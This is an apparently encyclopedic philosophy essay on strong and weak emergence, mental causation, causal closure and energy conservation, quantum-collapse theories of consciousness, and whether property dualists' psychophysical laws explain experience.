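Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. His example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Someone reading the rules would not expect "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid, but could deduce them with enough patience.

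Jessica Wilson defines weak and strong emergence in terms of causal powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a weakly emergent property has some but not all of the powers of its physical base, and no others, while a strongly emergent property has at least one power that its base lacks. If pain has only some of the powers of C-fibre firing, as she and Shoemaker proposed, it is weakly emergent. If it also had a power that C-fibre firing lacks, it would be strongly emergent. In *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, McLaughlin (2024) critically examines how she relates the two kinds to physicalism.

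These definitions differ on pains that have no effects. If no physical truth entails that the cook is in pain, and the pain has no effects, Chalmers counts it as strongly emergent. For Wilson it is not emergent in either sense, since even a weakly emergent property must have some powers. Chalmers separates emergent *qualities* from emergent *behaviour*. Someone could believe in new qualities that don't affect how particles move, or believe that particles in certain arrangements move in new ways without any new quality being involved. An emergentist who thinks that the cook's pain moved the cook's hand believes in both.

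Alexander held that a mental process and a neural process are a single process with a new quality. Someone who knew the laws of physics and the state of the universe before life began could predict where every piece of matter would end up, but not the new qualities. Yet Alexander insisted that the qualities matter, because without them the neural process would not have been the process it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets his view as very close to modern non-reductive physicalism, and treats Mill and Broad as the ancestors of strong emergence.

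Most accounts, including Broad's, treat an emergent property and its base as simultaneous. When the firing occurs, the pain occurs at the same time, by a basic law. Timothy O'Connor, who has defended strong emergentism since the 1990s, thinks this makes the connection mysterious. If pain is a basic ingredient of the world, he argues, something ought to cause it. On the account he developed with Hong Yu Wong, the pain comes after its cause, as other effects do. The basic properties of the cook's particles include a disposition to produce pain jointly, which they exercise only when they make up the right kind of structure. Mass and charge have observable effects nearly everywhere, but this disposition has none until there are nervous systems, so nobody watching the early universe could have suspected it.

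Pain therefore need not supervene on the brain. Earlier emergent states help to produce later ones, and if some of this causation is a matter of chance, two people could be in exactly the same physical state at the same moment, under our laws of nature, and still feel different things. O'Connor does not claim to know that this ever happens.

### Can a pain move a neuron?

Strong emergentists who believe in new powers think that pain changes what neurons do. Kim argued in 1999 that this downward causation is redundant, so a theory that requires it defeats itself. His argument is related to the exclusion argument but does not assume causal closure. Let M, P and P* again be the cook's pain, its neural base and the later neural state that the pain is supposed to cause. P is enough for M by the emergentist's own laws, and M is enough for P* by hypothesis. P is therefore enough for P*, and so qualifies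 as its cause. Kim adds that M cannot be a link in a causal chain from P to P*, because emergence is not a causal relation. He concludes that the pain makes no causal contribution of its own.

An emergentist can reply that, in Kim's story, P is enough for P* only because P brings pain with it and pain has certain effects. Without the laws about pain, the remaining laws may imply that the cook's neurons do something else. So the fact that P guarantees P* is a poor reason to think the pain has no effect. By that reasoning, a burning fuse would have no effect if the spark that lit it guaranteed the explosion.

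Kim answers that the fuse is a link in a causal chain and the pain is not. On O'Connor's account, the pain is also a link in an ordinary causal chain, because the firing causes the pain and the pain then causes P*. But the account implies a short delay between the firing and the pain, and it gives up the guarantee that physical duplicates always feel alike.

Paul Humphreys gives a more drastic reply to the argument. He proposes that the lower-level properties *fuse* into the emergent one and stop existing separately, as perhaps happens when particles become entangled. P then no longer competes with M. But neuroscientists can record the activity that accompanies a pain during the pain, so the base seems to survive, and fusion looks like the wrong model for the mind. In *Emergence and Downward Causation* (2010), Macdonald and Macdonald use a particular theory of mental causation to defend emergentism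 against the charge of incoherence.

Apart from Kim's argument, many people suspect that downward causation must break the laws of physics. McLaughlin denies this, although he thinks that there is no downward causation. Newton's second law equates force with mass times acceleration, but it does not specify which forces exist. If brains exerted a special force, we would add it to gravity and the other forces, and the law would still hold. Schrödinger's equation does not specify the energies in a system either, since it takes them as an input. McLaughlin thinks that Broad's theory could have been true, but that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that claim about the evidence at best overstated, because nobody can do the calculations that would show whether complex systems obey the basic laws alone.

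Chalmers also finds nothing incoherent in downward causation, and suggests where it might occur. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a system evolves smoothly by Schrödinger's equation until someone measures it, and then its state jumps. If measurement is a high-level event, then a high-level event changes what particles do. This shows that physicists can state such a law without contradiction, but not that physics leaves a gap for the mind to fill.

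### Did the neurons have the power all along?

Suppose that the cook's pain has a new power, *z*, to make certain neurons fire when they otherwise would not. The collapse objection is that *z* was never new. The firing of the C-fibres guarantees the pain, and the pain makes the neurons fire, so the C-fibres had the power to make the neurons fire, by way of the pain. The same goes for any power we assign to the pain. The supposedly new powers "collapse" into the base, and C-fibres turn out to have more powers than we thought. O'Connor raised this problem against his own side in 1994, and Elanor Taylor developed it in 2015. Broad had seen something like it, but did not think it mattered. He held that saying silver has "latent" properties which only chlorine brings out is practically equivalent to saying that the two combine by a special law.

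One reply distinguishes having a power directly from having it through something else. The hot pan had the power to burn the cook's hand and, through the burn, to send the cook to the tap, but the burn also had the power to send the cook there. Similarly, the C-fibres might have *z* only because they produce something that has it directly.

Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson offered several replies in 2017. One ties novelty to a list of basic interactions, of which the known ones are gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. A power is new relative to that list if those interactions alone could not give it to anything. If *z* depends on a further interaction that appears only in brains, then *z* is new relative to the list, even though the C-fibres also have *z* once we add the further interaction. This seems a fair statement of what emergentists meant, since they never denied that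 brains produce pains. But it makes novelty depend on which interactions we choose to list, and a critic can ask why the list should leave out the further one. *Power emergentism and the collapse problem* rejects Baysan and Wilson's defence and argues that emergentists should adopt an account based on explanation instead of powers.

Other philosophers accept the collapse. Sydney Shoemaker distinguished the powers that particles show on their own or in ordinary combinations, which he called "micro-manifest", from "micro-latent" powers, which appear only in special arrangements. For him, emergence occurs when micro-latent powers appear. Carl Gillett also gives the new powers to the parts, but says that the whole determines, without causing, which powers its parts have. David Yates's example is the bent shape of a water molecule, which fixes how electric charge is spread across it and therefore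 how it lines up in an electric field. Sceptics answer that the positions of the atoms fix the shape, so a complete description of the atoms would explain everything the shape explains.

Shoemaker also used latent powers to challenge the need for emergent properties, since we can attribute any strange behaviour of a complex system to hidden dispositions of its particles. O'Connor and Wong reply that this would make physics an untidy list of exceptions, when a single family of properties belonging to the whole could account for all of them. The strength of this reply depends on what the exceptions look like, and so far nobody has found any.

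The objection and the replies differ less about neurons than they seem to. On every version, a physicist who knew only how particles behave outside brains would wrongly predict what the cook's neurons do. Chalmers makes this point about any attempt to save the lower-level laws by adding special clauses for special arrangements. The collapse threatens the causal role of pain. If the particles have *z* themselves, then the neurons fire because of what the particles can do, and we have new physics but no reason to think that pain makes the difference emergentists about the mind wanted it to make.

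### Emergence as a score

Scientists who study complex systems also speak of emergence. In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed a measure of "causal emergence". *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) illustrates the idea with a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions of all the particles in the room would let us predict the reading, but they weren't necessary for it, because countless other arrangements would have given the same one, whereas the temperature of the room was necessary. List and Menzies made a similar point about Sophie the pigeon, but without a numerical measure.

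Their measure is *effective information*. We put a model into each state in its fixed set equally often and calculate how many bits of information the state we chose gives us about the state that follows. Suppose a model has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, with a probability of 1/3 each. If it is in the fourth, it always stays there.

1. If we don't know which state we started from, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four. That is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty.
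2. If we started from one of the first three, three possibilities remain, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If we started from the fourth, there is no uncertainty. The average is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits.
3. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

We can now merge the three shuffling states into a single state, A, and call the remaining one B. A always leads to A, and B to B. We have 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state if we don't know the current one, and none if we do, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information than the detailed one, which Hoel calls causal emergence.

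The extra 0.19 bits depend on how often we set each state. Three out of every four settings fall within A in the detailed model, but only half do in the merged model. If we set the merged model to A three-quarters of the time, its effective information drops to 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed model's.

Hoel revised the theory in 2025, partly because critics had objected to the equal weighting and partly because the old theory picked out one best scale and ignored the others. The new theory starts from the *sufficiency* of a cause, which is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its *necessity*, which is high when the effect is unlikely without the cause. One version of the resulting score equals effective information divided by its highest possible value for that number of states. On this version, the four-state model scores 0.41. Merging two of the shuffling states raises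 the score to 0.58, and merging the third with them raises it to 1. Each merger contributes the gain it produces, here 0.17 for the first and 0.42 for the second. Hoel's calculations still weight the states at each scale equally, but the gain no longer depends entirely on this. With A set three-quarters of the time, the merged model would score 0.81, still well above 0.41.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that a reductionist can accept causal emergence. Anyone who has the detailed four-state model can derive the merged one from it, and Hoel agrees that the higher-level descriptions reduce to the lower-level ones. In Chalmers's terms, the merged state is at most weakly emergent. The result helps a non-reductive physicalist who wants to say that a higher-level description can be the better causal one. It doesn't help anyone who thinks that experience is an addition to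 the physical world, because a zombie cook's brain would get the same score as the cook's. The score depends only on how likely a system is to go from one state to another.

### What emergentists say of qualia

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a being with unlimited powers of reasoning could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness. Other emergentists suspect there are more cases, but they too tend to begin with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several of their reasons.

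Emergentists point out that qualities such as the redness of a patch or the sound of a trumpet seem simple, while the neural processes behind them are very complicated. They also point out that we seem to be directly aware of our experiences. A physicalist will probably say that a pain is one brain state and our awareness of it is another, which the pain normally causes. But then something else could cause the awareness, and a person lying contentedly on a warm beach could be convinced that they were in agony on a rack. It is hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about how they feel. Emergentists also appeal to the unity of experience. A cook who drops a hot pan sees it, hears it fall and feels the burn in a single experience, although separate networks in the brain handle the sight, the sound and the pain.

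These arguments rest on introspection, and physicalists have some evidence that introspection misleads. For example, the experience of "split-brain" patients, in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, seems less unified than ours. So the unity may be something that brains achieve more or less well, not a basic feature of the mind. O'Connor and Wong reply that a philosopher who says that experience is not as it seems is closer to "denying the data" than to refuting vitalism. This is a good reply to people who call qualia an illusion, but it does not answer Balog, who accepts that pain feels as it does and says that the feeling is physical.

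Emergentists disagree about whether qualia have effects, but both sides treat the connection between certain brain states and pain as basic, so neither explains why burns hurt. Accepting such a connection without explanation is what Alexander meant by natural piety. Levine objected that it would be odd for a basic fact to appear first in something as complicated as a brain, and similar worries led Thomas Nagel and Galen Strawson to look for some simple form of experience in all matter. Jessica Wilson replies for the emergentists that physicists have added basic laws before, when electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force turned out not to follow from the laws they already had. But those forces act between single particles, whereas a law for pain would apply only to something with a nervous system or something equally complicated.

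## Does physics leave room for irreducible mental causes?

We should not expect studies of single particles to reveal a law that applies only in nervous systems. Many philosophers nevertheless think physics excludes such a law, because physics supports causal closure. But closure has a weaker and a stronger form, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the other.

### What closure has to exclude

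The stronger principle, that physical effects have only physical causes, excludes every non-physical cause. The weaker principle, that physical effects have sufficient physical causes, excludes less than it seems to. If C-fibre firing guarantees pain by a basic law, and the pain makes a motor neuron fire, then the C-fibre firing is sufficient for the motor neuron's firing, as Kim argued against the emergentists. The weaker principle is then true even though the pain is also a cause. David Yates argues in *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics* that the usual formulations of closure fail to exclude emergent causes for similar reasons. He proposes a "strong completeness" principle that does exclude them, but thinks it needs additional evidence.

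The *same-laws claim* is that the laws we learn from matter outside brains also hold inside them. Believers in new mental powers deny this. If the claim is true, someone who knew only how mindless matter behaves could in principle predict what the cook's neurons will do, or at least the probabilities if some events are a matter of chance. Unlike the stronger principle, it allows a mental cause that never changes the outcome. But it excludes new mental powers over neurons, so the evidence for closure is most useful where it supports this claim.

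### The end of vital forces

Papineau made a detailed historical case for the weaker principle in a 2001 article, "The Rise of Physicalism". According to a blog post about it, *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011), he holds that the evidence built up slowly over centuries and became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century, when physicalism displaced vitalism and other rivals.

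Gibb reports in *Physical Determinability* that Papineau originally expected closure to follow from the conservation of energy. He changed his mind because the conservation laws do not specify what kinds of energy there are. A special mental energy that converted into heat and motion at a fixed rate would leave the total unchanged. Someone researching vitalism adds, in a comment under *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, that early believers in the interchangeability of energy applied the idea to vital forces too, and realized only later that there was no separate vital energy.

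Papineau therefore needed other reasons to think that there are no mental forces, and he gave two. The first is an induction from the history of physics, in which forces that looked special have regularly turned out to be combinations of a few basic ones that conserve energy. *In Defence of Interactionism* (Koksvik 2006) describes the standard example, friction. A rock thrown upwards regains speed as it falls, but a body slowed by friction does not speed up again, so its energy seems to have vanished. In fact the energy has become heat. The second argument is from physiology. If mental forces existed, they would show some sign, and detailed research on living bodies has revealed none.

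Koksvik answers the induction by noting that dualists think the mind is unlike anything else in nature. Friction and similar cases involve no minds, so treating them as conclusive about brains assumes that dualism is false. This is a reasonable point about the limits of the induction, but a vitalist could have said the same about living things and would have been mistaken. The physiological argument is stronger here because its evidence comes from bodies with minds.

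### Does a mental cause break the conservation of energy?

Leibniz used conservation laws against interactionism, and philosophers still do. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, state the argument roughly as follows:

1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. Energy is conserved in brains.
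3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

The argument from energy conservation applies equally to people who believe in souls and to property dualists who think pain has effects. The total energy in a brain can vary, because the brain constantly takes in energy and gives it off, but conservation requires that the energy in any region change only by as much as flows across the region's boundary. Cucu and Pitts compare this to a room where nobody is born or dies, so the number of people changes only when someone uses a door.

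Broad rejected the first premise. He suggested that mental events might prompt transfers of energy between physical events without supplying any. Gibb points out that, even without mental energy, closure follows from conservation only if we assume that Broad is wrong about this. We must also assume that a non-physical event could affect a physical system only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in it, or by redistributing them. Gibb rejects the second assumption. On her view a mental event is a *double preventer*, which stops something that would have stopped the neural causes from producing the movement. This avoids mental energy but doesn't obviously save the same-laws claim. If the obstacle would have occurred under physical laws alone, then the mental event has still changed what happens in the brain.

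Cucu and Pitts think Broad's suggestion fails because conservation holds at every point in space. If energy disappeared in one part of the brain and reappeared in another without passing through the space between, the total would be unchanged, but conservation would have failed in both places.

They also appeal to a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. If the laws are the same at all times, energy is conserved, and if they are the same in all places, momentum is conserved. The converse also holds. If a mind acts on only one brain, and only at some moments, the laws are not the same at all times and places, so energy and momentum cannot be conserved where and when it acts.

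They show this by calculating what would happen on a proposal of E. J. Lowe's, that the mind might slightly change physical constants such as the charge on the electron. Their simplified model has one field, φ, with a value at each point along a line. A number *k* stands in for the physical constant, and the energy at each point is

½(rate of change of φ over time)² + ½(rate of change of φ along the line)² + ½*k*φ².

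If *k* never changes, the energy at a point changes only by flowing in or out. If the mind varies *k* over time, extra energy appears at the point at a rate of ½φ² times the rate at which *k* changes. Wherever *k* stays the same, the extra term is zero and energy is conserved as usual, whatever happens inside brains.

The same mathematics that refutes Broad and Lowe also undermines the original argument. Energy is conserved where the symmetry holds, and interactionists deny that it holds in brains. Anyone who insists on the second premise is therefore assuming that interactionism is false. Cucu and Pitts advise interactionists to accept that energy is not conserved when minds act and to stop looking for ways to hide this.

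Edward Averill and B. F. Keating had made a similar point in 1981. The law for momentum is that a system's total momentum stays the same if the total external force on it is zero. If the mind exerts a force on the brain, the external force is not zero, so the law does not apply and is not violated. Koksvik objects that all our evidence for such laws comes from physical forces and does not support a wider law that also covers mental ones.

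Koksvik prefers to argue that nobody has tested the conservation of energy in the brain, where a mental cause would act. We can compare the calories people eat with the heat and waste they give off, but these measurements are far too coarse to reveal a tiny discrepancy in a brain. He adds that a mind might slow particles down as often as it speeds them up, so that most of the discrepancies would cancel out.

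Conservation therefore gives no independent reason to reject mental causes. Cucu and Pitts conclude that a good objection would have to come from studying the brain, and *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) also directs critics of interactionism to neuroscience.

### Electrons inside and outside the head

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, offers a more direct argument for the same-laws claim:

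1. Brains consist of electrons, protons and neutrons, which interact through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces.
2. One theory covers all of these, a quantum field theory that Carroll calls the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak.
3. The theory applies wherever gravity is weak and particles exchange less than a certain amount of energy when they interact. Experiments have confirmed it up to about 10¹¹ electron volts, and chemical reactions in the body involve less than 10².
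4. So brains are well within its range. Given the complete state of a brain, its equations fix how that state will develop, apart from the element of chance in quantum measurement.
5. A mental property must therefore either change these equations or make no difference to anything we do.
6. If it changes them, its defenders owe us an exact account of the change. If it makes no difference, it can't explain why we cry at funerals or talk about our experiences, and so it does little to explain consciousness as we know it.

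To show how demanding the first option is, Carroll asks what would happen if electrons could be either happy or sad. Physicists calculate how electrons scatter by adding up contributions from every state an electron can be in, so an extra pair of states would noticeably change the results, and experiments rule this out. If every electron were happy, their happiness would have no effect on the results or on anything else.

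Strong emergentists avoid this problem by saying that the new effects appear only in complex systems. Carroll concedes that existing data do not strictly exclude this, since particle physicists usually study a few particles at a time. But he objects that the proposal conflicts with *locality*, the principle that a field at one point responds only to the fields at that point. An electron has no way to detect whether it is in a rock or a brain. Bacteria can change which genes they use when their population becomes dense because, unlike an electron, each bacterium has internal parts that register its surroundings.

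Carroll also denies that brains are extreme environments by the standards of particle physics. A brain contains about 10²⁷ particles, but if we divide it into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, there is less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

Emergentists should question the move from the third claim to the fourth. Placing a brain within the theory's range because its energies are low assumes that only energy and gravity matter, and emergentists say that organization matters too. But this is not a small addition to physics, because it means giving up locality in a theory that has otherwise been extremely successful. Carroll's argument makes the same-laws claim probable and puts the burden on emergentists to say exactly what changes and when.

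The argument does not establish the stronger principle, although Carroll describes closure in those terms. He thinks that conscious states have causal roles at a higher level of description. For example, if we learn that someone was conscious of being watched, we can predict much of what they will do. A non-reductive physicalist can accept all six steps and say that pain makes a difference because it depends on the physical state that the equations describe.

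### An opening in quantum mechanics?

Carroll's fourth step makes an exception for measurement, which Chalmers thinks may leave room for irreducible mental causes. In quantum mechanics, an electron can be in a *superposition* of two places, a state that assigns it no single position. When someone measures its position, the electron turns up in one place, with a probability given by the Born rule, and the state is said to *collapse*. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement and whether collapse really happens.

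In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes the wave function to collapse. Chalmers and McQueen (2021) develop this idea, without endorsing it, in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*. They note that physicists tend to dismiss it because it leads to dualism, while philosophers dismiss interactionist dualism because they take physics to be causally closed. If consciousness causes collapse, physics is not causally closed, so neither objection counts against the two views taken together.

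On their theory, consciousness resists superposition. Suppose an electron in a superposition of places *a* and *b* meets a detector, and the cook looks at the detector. The detector, the cook's eyes and the early stages of visual processing each enter a superposition in turn. If the superposition spread to the brain states that go with experience, the cook would be in a superposition of seeing *a* and seeing *b*. Consciousness resists this, so the brain, the detector and the electron all collapse into one result.

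In the simplest version, consciousness can never be in a superposition. This version fails because of the *quantum Zeno effect*. Quantum states change gradually, so a system moving from one state to another must pass through superpositions of the two. Just after the change begins, the old state still has nearly all the probability, so a collapse at that moment almost certainly returns the system to it. If collapses happen continuously, the system never leaves the old state. Physicists can slow a system's change in this way by measuring it often enough. If consciousness could never enter a superposition, an unconscious person could therefore never wake up.

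Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of consciousness but make them unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, in which collapse works like a gambling game. Two players with $60 and $40 bet a dollar on each toss of a coin until one has all the money, and the first player wins 60% of the time. The shares of a superposition's two parts fluctuate in a similar way until only one part remains, and each part's initial share sets its chance of winning, as the Born rule requires. In Chalmers and McQueen's version, superpositions of very different experiences collapse quickly and those of similar experiences collapse slowly, so small superpositions can last long enough for the mind to change.

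Chalmers and McQueen still need an exact physical property that goes with experience. For illustration they use the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which gives each system a number, Φ, that measures how far the causal powers of the whole exceed those of its parts. The theory also gives the system a *Q-shape*, a mathematical structure that represents what its experience is like. Okon and Sebastián's *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018) develops a rival version in which Φ resists superposition. Chalmers and McQueen object that seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one could have the same Φ, so someone looking at a screen in a superposition of the two colours would stay in a superposition of both experiences. They choose the Q-shape instead because it would differ between the two.

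### How to test it

Integrated information theory assigns some consciousness even to two connected units that swap states at each step. With one unit on and the other off, the pair has the same Φ as when both are off, but a different Q-shape. Chalmers and McQueen propose using a quantum computer to put such a pair into a superposition of the two states. A lasting superposition produces interference, as in the double-slit experiment. If interference appears, the version of their theory that combines fast collapse with standard integrated information theory is false. If it does not, that is some evidence that the Q-shape resists superposition.

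Experimenters built a similar quantum circuit in 2016, but information in it flows only one way, so its Φ is probably zero and it doesn't test the theory. Chalmers and McQueen expect that a suitable circuit can be built and that the simple version of the theory will fail. Defenders of the theory could then say that consciousness begins only above some threshold of Φ, that collapse is slow, or that integrated information theory is wrong. The idea as a whole is therefore much harder to refute than any one version of it. By 2019 physicists had observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, which suggests that such molecules fall below any threshold for fast collapse.

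The decisive experiment would look for interference in an isolated human being. Interference would show that humans, and therefore consciousness, do not collapse quantum states. Its absence would be evidence that something about humans causes collapse. Chalmers and McQueen call the experiment far-fetched and suggest that simulating a brain on a quantum computer might be easier.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a resurgence of interest in the view that consciousness causes quantum collapse, while *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) calls it "historically relevant but discredited". The latter quotes the physicist John Bell, who asked whether the universe had waited thousands of millions of years to collapse until a single-celled creature appeared, or until someone with a PhD did. The view implies that no collapse occurred until something first had experiences.

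*Integrated Information in Relational Quantum Dynamics (RQD)* (2025) considers whether systems with high integrated information (Φ) might produce different collapse statistics from those with low Φ, and calls the idea "purely speculative at this stage". Related theories that give consciousness no role are easier to test. In September 2026, FQxI's *What kills Schrödinger's cat?* reported that an underground experiment had ruled out one such theory, which linked gravity to the loss of quantum behaviour in larger objects.

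Even a positive result would not show that the mind is non-physical. Chalmers and McQueen point out that a materialist could identify consciousness with the physical Q-shape, and that no experiment could determine whether the experience or its physical counterpart caused the collapse. For a dualist, they prefer the view that the experience caused it, because this gives consciousness a causal role.

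The theory also gives consciousness a limited role. If collapse always follows the Born rule, the cook's experience helps to settle which of several possible actions occurs, but it does not make the sensible one more likely. A physical property that collapsed states in the same way would produce the same pattern of behaviour. Chalmers and McQueen accept most of this objection and ask why consciousness should need a greater role. An interactionist has good reason to want one if pain is meant to explain why people in pain usually go to the tap. The theory could provide that role if conscious choices biased the probabilities, but Chalmers and McQueen do not find that version especially attractive.

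### What would show up in a neuron?

Interactionists and emergentists should expect different evidence depending on how they think the mind acts:

| How the mind acts | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| A new force, or altered constants | Neurons that fire when the known forces would not make them, with small unexplained gains or losses of energy |
| Collapse with biased probabilities | Events in conscious brains that depart from the Born rule |
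| Collapse that follows the Born rule | Ordinary neural activity, but no interference in an isolated conscious system |

Nobody has found any of these. Physics laboratories could miss the second because, as Carroll observes, a Born rule that changed only in the presence of minds would not affect experiments with non-conscious equipment. The third would not show up in ordinary recordings of neurons.

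Papineau's argument from physiology concerns the first, and there the lack of evidence counts for more. It is not conclusive, because no one can calculate from basic physics what a whole neuron should do, and the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield has asked how anyone could know that the energy changes are not too small to notice. A neuron on the verge of firing might need only a slight push. But if pain sends the cook to the tap by such pushes, they must regularly fire particular neurons that would otherwise not fire. Researchers could look for this by comparing neurons in a conscious brain with similar neurons under anaesthesia or in a dish, and checking whether the physical differences between the settings explain every difference in firing.

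## Do the property dualist's laws explain experience?

Whether or not pain has physical effects, a property dualist needs laws that determine which physical states come with pain. Without them, it would be a coincidence that the cook's burns always hurt. Dualists reject physicalism largely because it doesn't explain why C-fibre firing hurts, so it is fair to ask how much their own laws explain.

### Experience as a basic ingredient

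Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electricity and magnetism through known mechanical processes. James Clerk Maxwell and others therefore added electric charge and electromagnetic forces to physics as basic ingredients, with their own laws. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, proposes treating experience the same way, as a basic feature of the world alongside mass, charge and space-time. Psychophysical laws would connect it to the rest. He calls this position *naturalistic dualism*.

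On this view, the laws of physics stay as they are. Chalmers admits that the new laws would not explain why there is any experience at all, but he points out that physics doesn't explain why there is any matter either. The new laws would explain particular experiences, though. The cook's pain would follow from these laws and the state of the cook's brain, much as a stone's fall follows from the law of gravity and the stone's position.

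Chalmers expects the laws to be simple, because the basic laws of physics are. In a 1996 passage that Schaffer quotes, he hopes for laws short enough to write on a T-shirt. Finding them would be unusually hard, since nobody can observe another person's experience. Researchers have to work from their own experience and other people's reports, so they must also rely heavily on thought experiments and considerations of simplicity.

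### Three candidate principles

Chalmers's first principle, structural coherence, is that the structure of experience matches the structure of awareness, by which he means the brain's making information directly available for controlling behaviour and verbal report. For example, the colours we experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system also analyses light along three dimensions. By studying a bat's brain, we might therefore learn which of its experiences resemble one another, but we would not learn what any of them was like. Swapping experiences of red and green throughout, for instance, would leave the structure unchanged.

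**Organizational invariance.** A system's functional organization is the pattern of causes and effects among its parts. We describe it by listing the parts, the states each can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. Chalmers's second principle is that any two systems with the same organization, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences. On this principle, if engineers built a copy of the cook's brain with a silicon chip in place of each neuron, the copy would feel the same burn. The principle concerns only our laws of nature, so it is compatible with the possibility of zombies. Unlike a functionalist, Chalmers does not think that pain is a kind of organization, but *Naturalistic dualism* (Chalmers 2017) still treats organizational properties as the ones directly relevant to experience.

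**The double-aspect theory of information.** Chalmers's candidate for a basic law is that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. He does not regard the other two principles as basic, because awareness and organization are high-level notions. He uses "information" in roughly Claude Shannon's sense, to mean a set of possible states and the differences between them. When we see colours, the differences between our experiences correspond to differences in the brain's processing, and Chalmers suggests that the experience and the processing are two aspects of the same information. If all information has an experiential aspect, even a thermostat may have some very simple experience. Otherwise, the law must also specify which information has one. Chalmers calls the proposal "more of an idea than a theory".

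### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends organizational invariance with a thought experiment:

1. Suppose invariance is false, and a silicon robot has the same organization as a conscious person but no experience.
2. Surgeons replace the person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to the same inputs with the same outputs. The organization never changes, so the person says and does the same things at every stage.
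3. The person is conscious at the start. At the end, the person is a copy of the robot and feels nothing. Experience must therefore either vanish suddenly at some stage or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron could wipe out someone's entire field of vision. No known basic law contains such a jump.
5. If it faded, there would be someone in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who watches a basketball game and exclaims at the bright red uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels the mildest twinge.
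6. Joe is rational and nothing in his thinking has malfunctioned, so it is very implausible that he could be so wrong about his own experience.
7. So experience neither vanishes nor fades, and the robot is conscious after all.

Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. It does not require that anyone could build the chips. If no chip could do a neuron's job, there could be no silicon copy of the cook, and the principle would not apply to silicon.

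Critics have mostly concentrated on Joe. John Searle suggested that a patient in Joe's position might know what was happening and want to cry out "I'm going totally blind", while hearing their own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers answers that this horrified thought could not occur anywhere in Joe's brain, because the remaining neurons do what they did before and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did.

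Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their experience. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) reports Ned Block's 2023 objection that this reply begs the question. Joe's introspection fails completely, which looks like a malfunction. We can call him healthy only if we assume that a healthy person's organization is enough for health, and anyone who doubts invariance will doubt that too. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument, because our evidence that rational people are usually right about their experiences comes entirely from people whose brains are made of neurons.

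Mogensen denies that experience must either vanish or fade. Suppose that seeing the game is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, just as water has to be H2O. As the surgeons work, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether the thing that has it still counts as a brain. At Joe's stage it is indeterminate whether he is having the original vivid experience, but determinate that he is having no other. No single replacement ends his experience, and he never has a faded experience to be wrong about.

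A dualist who denied invariance would have trouble using this reply, which Mogensen illustrates with a biological theory on which experience *is* a kind of brain activity. If a basic law produced experience only in brains, the law would have to contain the vague word "brain", and it would be strange for a basic law of nature to depend on what counts as a brain.

At best, the argument shows that the robot feels something, since a robot that saw blue where we see red would not be wrong about how vivid its experience was. Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment. If the robot sees blue, there must be two stages in the series that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in someone's head as a backup, with a switch. Each time they flipped it, an apple would go from looking red to looking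 blue, or back, but the person would notice nothing, because their organization would stay the same. Chalmers once thought this argument was stronger, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers the one about fading.

Physicalists can accept either argument. Even if both succeed, they show only which physical features matter to experience in our world, and do not explain why.

### Many experiences, few laws

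Bennett (2021), in *Why I am not a dualist*, starts from the demand for simplicity. There are many kinds of experience, and each goes with some brain state. A dualist who wrote a separate basic law for each would only be listing the facts that need explaining. Bennett therefore thinks a minimally plausible dualism should have only a few basic kinds of experience and a few basic laws, from which the rest follows.

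She finds it odd that dualists think science could never discover a physical explanation of experience but could discover this small stock of laws. Dualists can partly answer her. They are pessimistic about physics because physical accounts explain only structure and function, and this objection doesn't apply to a theory that takes experience as basic. But their answer gives us no positive reason to expect simple laws.

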